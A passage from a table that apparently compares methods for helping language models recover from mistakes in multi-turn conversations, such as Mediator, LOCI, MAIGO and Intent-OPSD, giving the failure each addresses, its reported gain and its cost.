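| Mediator | Misunderstood request | 20–24 points | Additional model call for each rewrite | **No** |
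| Summarising the history | Cluttered history | 1.1 points | May lose necessary details | **No** |
| Removing earlier replies | Carried-over mistakes | 2.7 points | Also removes useful drafts | **No** |
| LOCI | Misread requirement | 46–79% fewer exchanges to recover in Twenty Questions | List of possible requests, and a user who notices the error | **No** |
| *Found in Conversation* | Premature answers and poor use of split requests | 75–100% of the loss on arithmetic | Two stages of training | **No** |
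| Single-turn anchors | Reliance on earlier replies | 22 points on arithmetic for Qwen2.5-7B | Training with rewards | **No** |
| *MAIGO* | Carried-over mistakes | 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B | About 6,400 training examples per kind of task | **No** |
| Intent-OPSD | Outdated or rejected requirements | 11 points, but 7 after rejected changes | Training on matched versions of each task | **No** |
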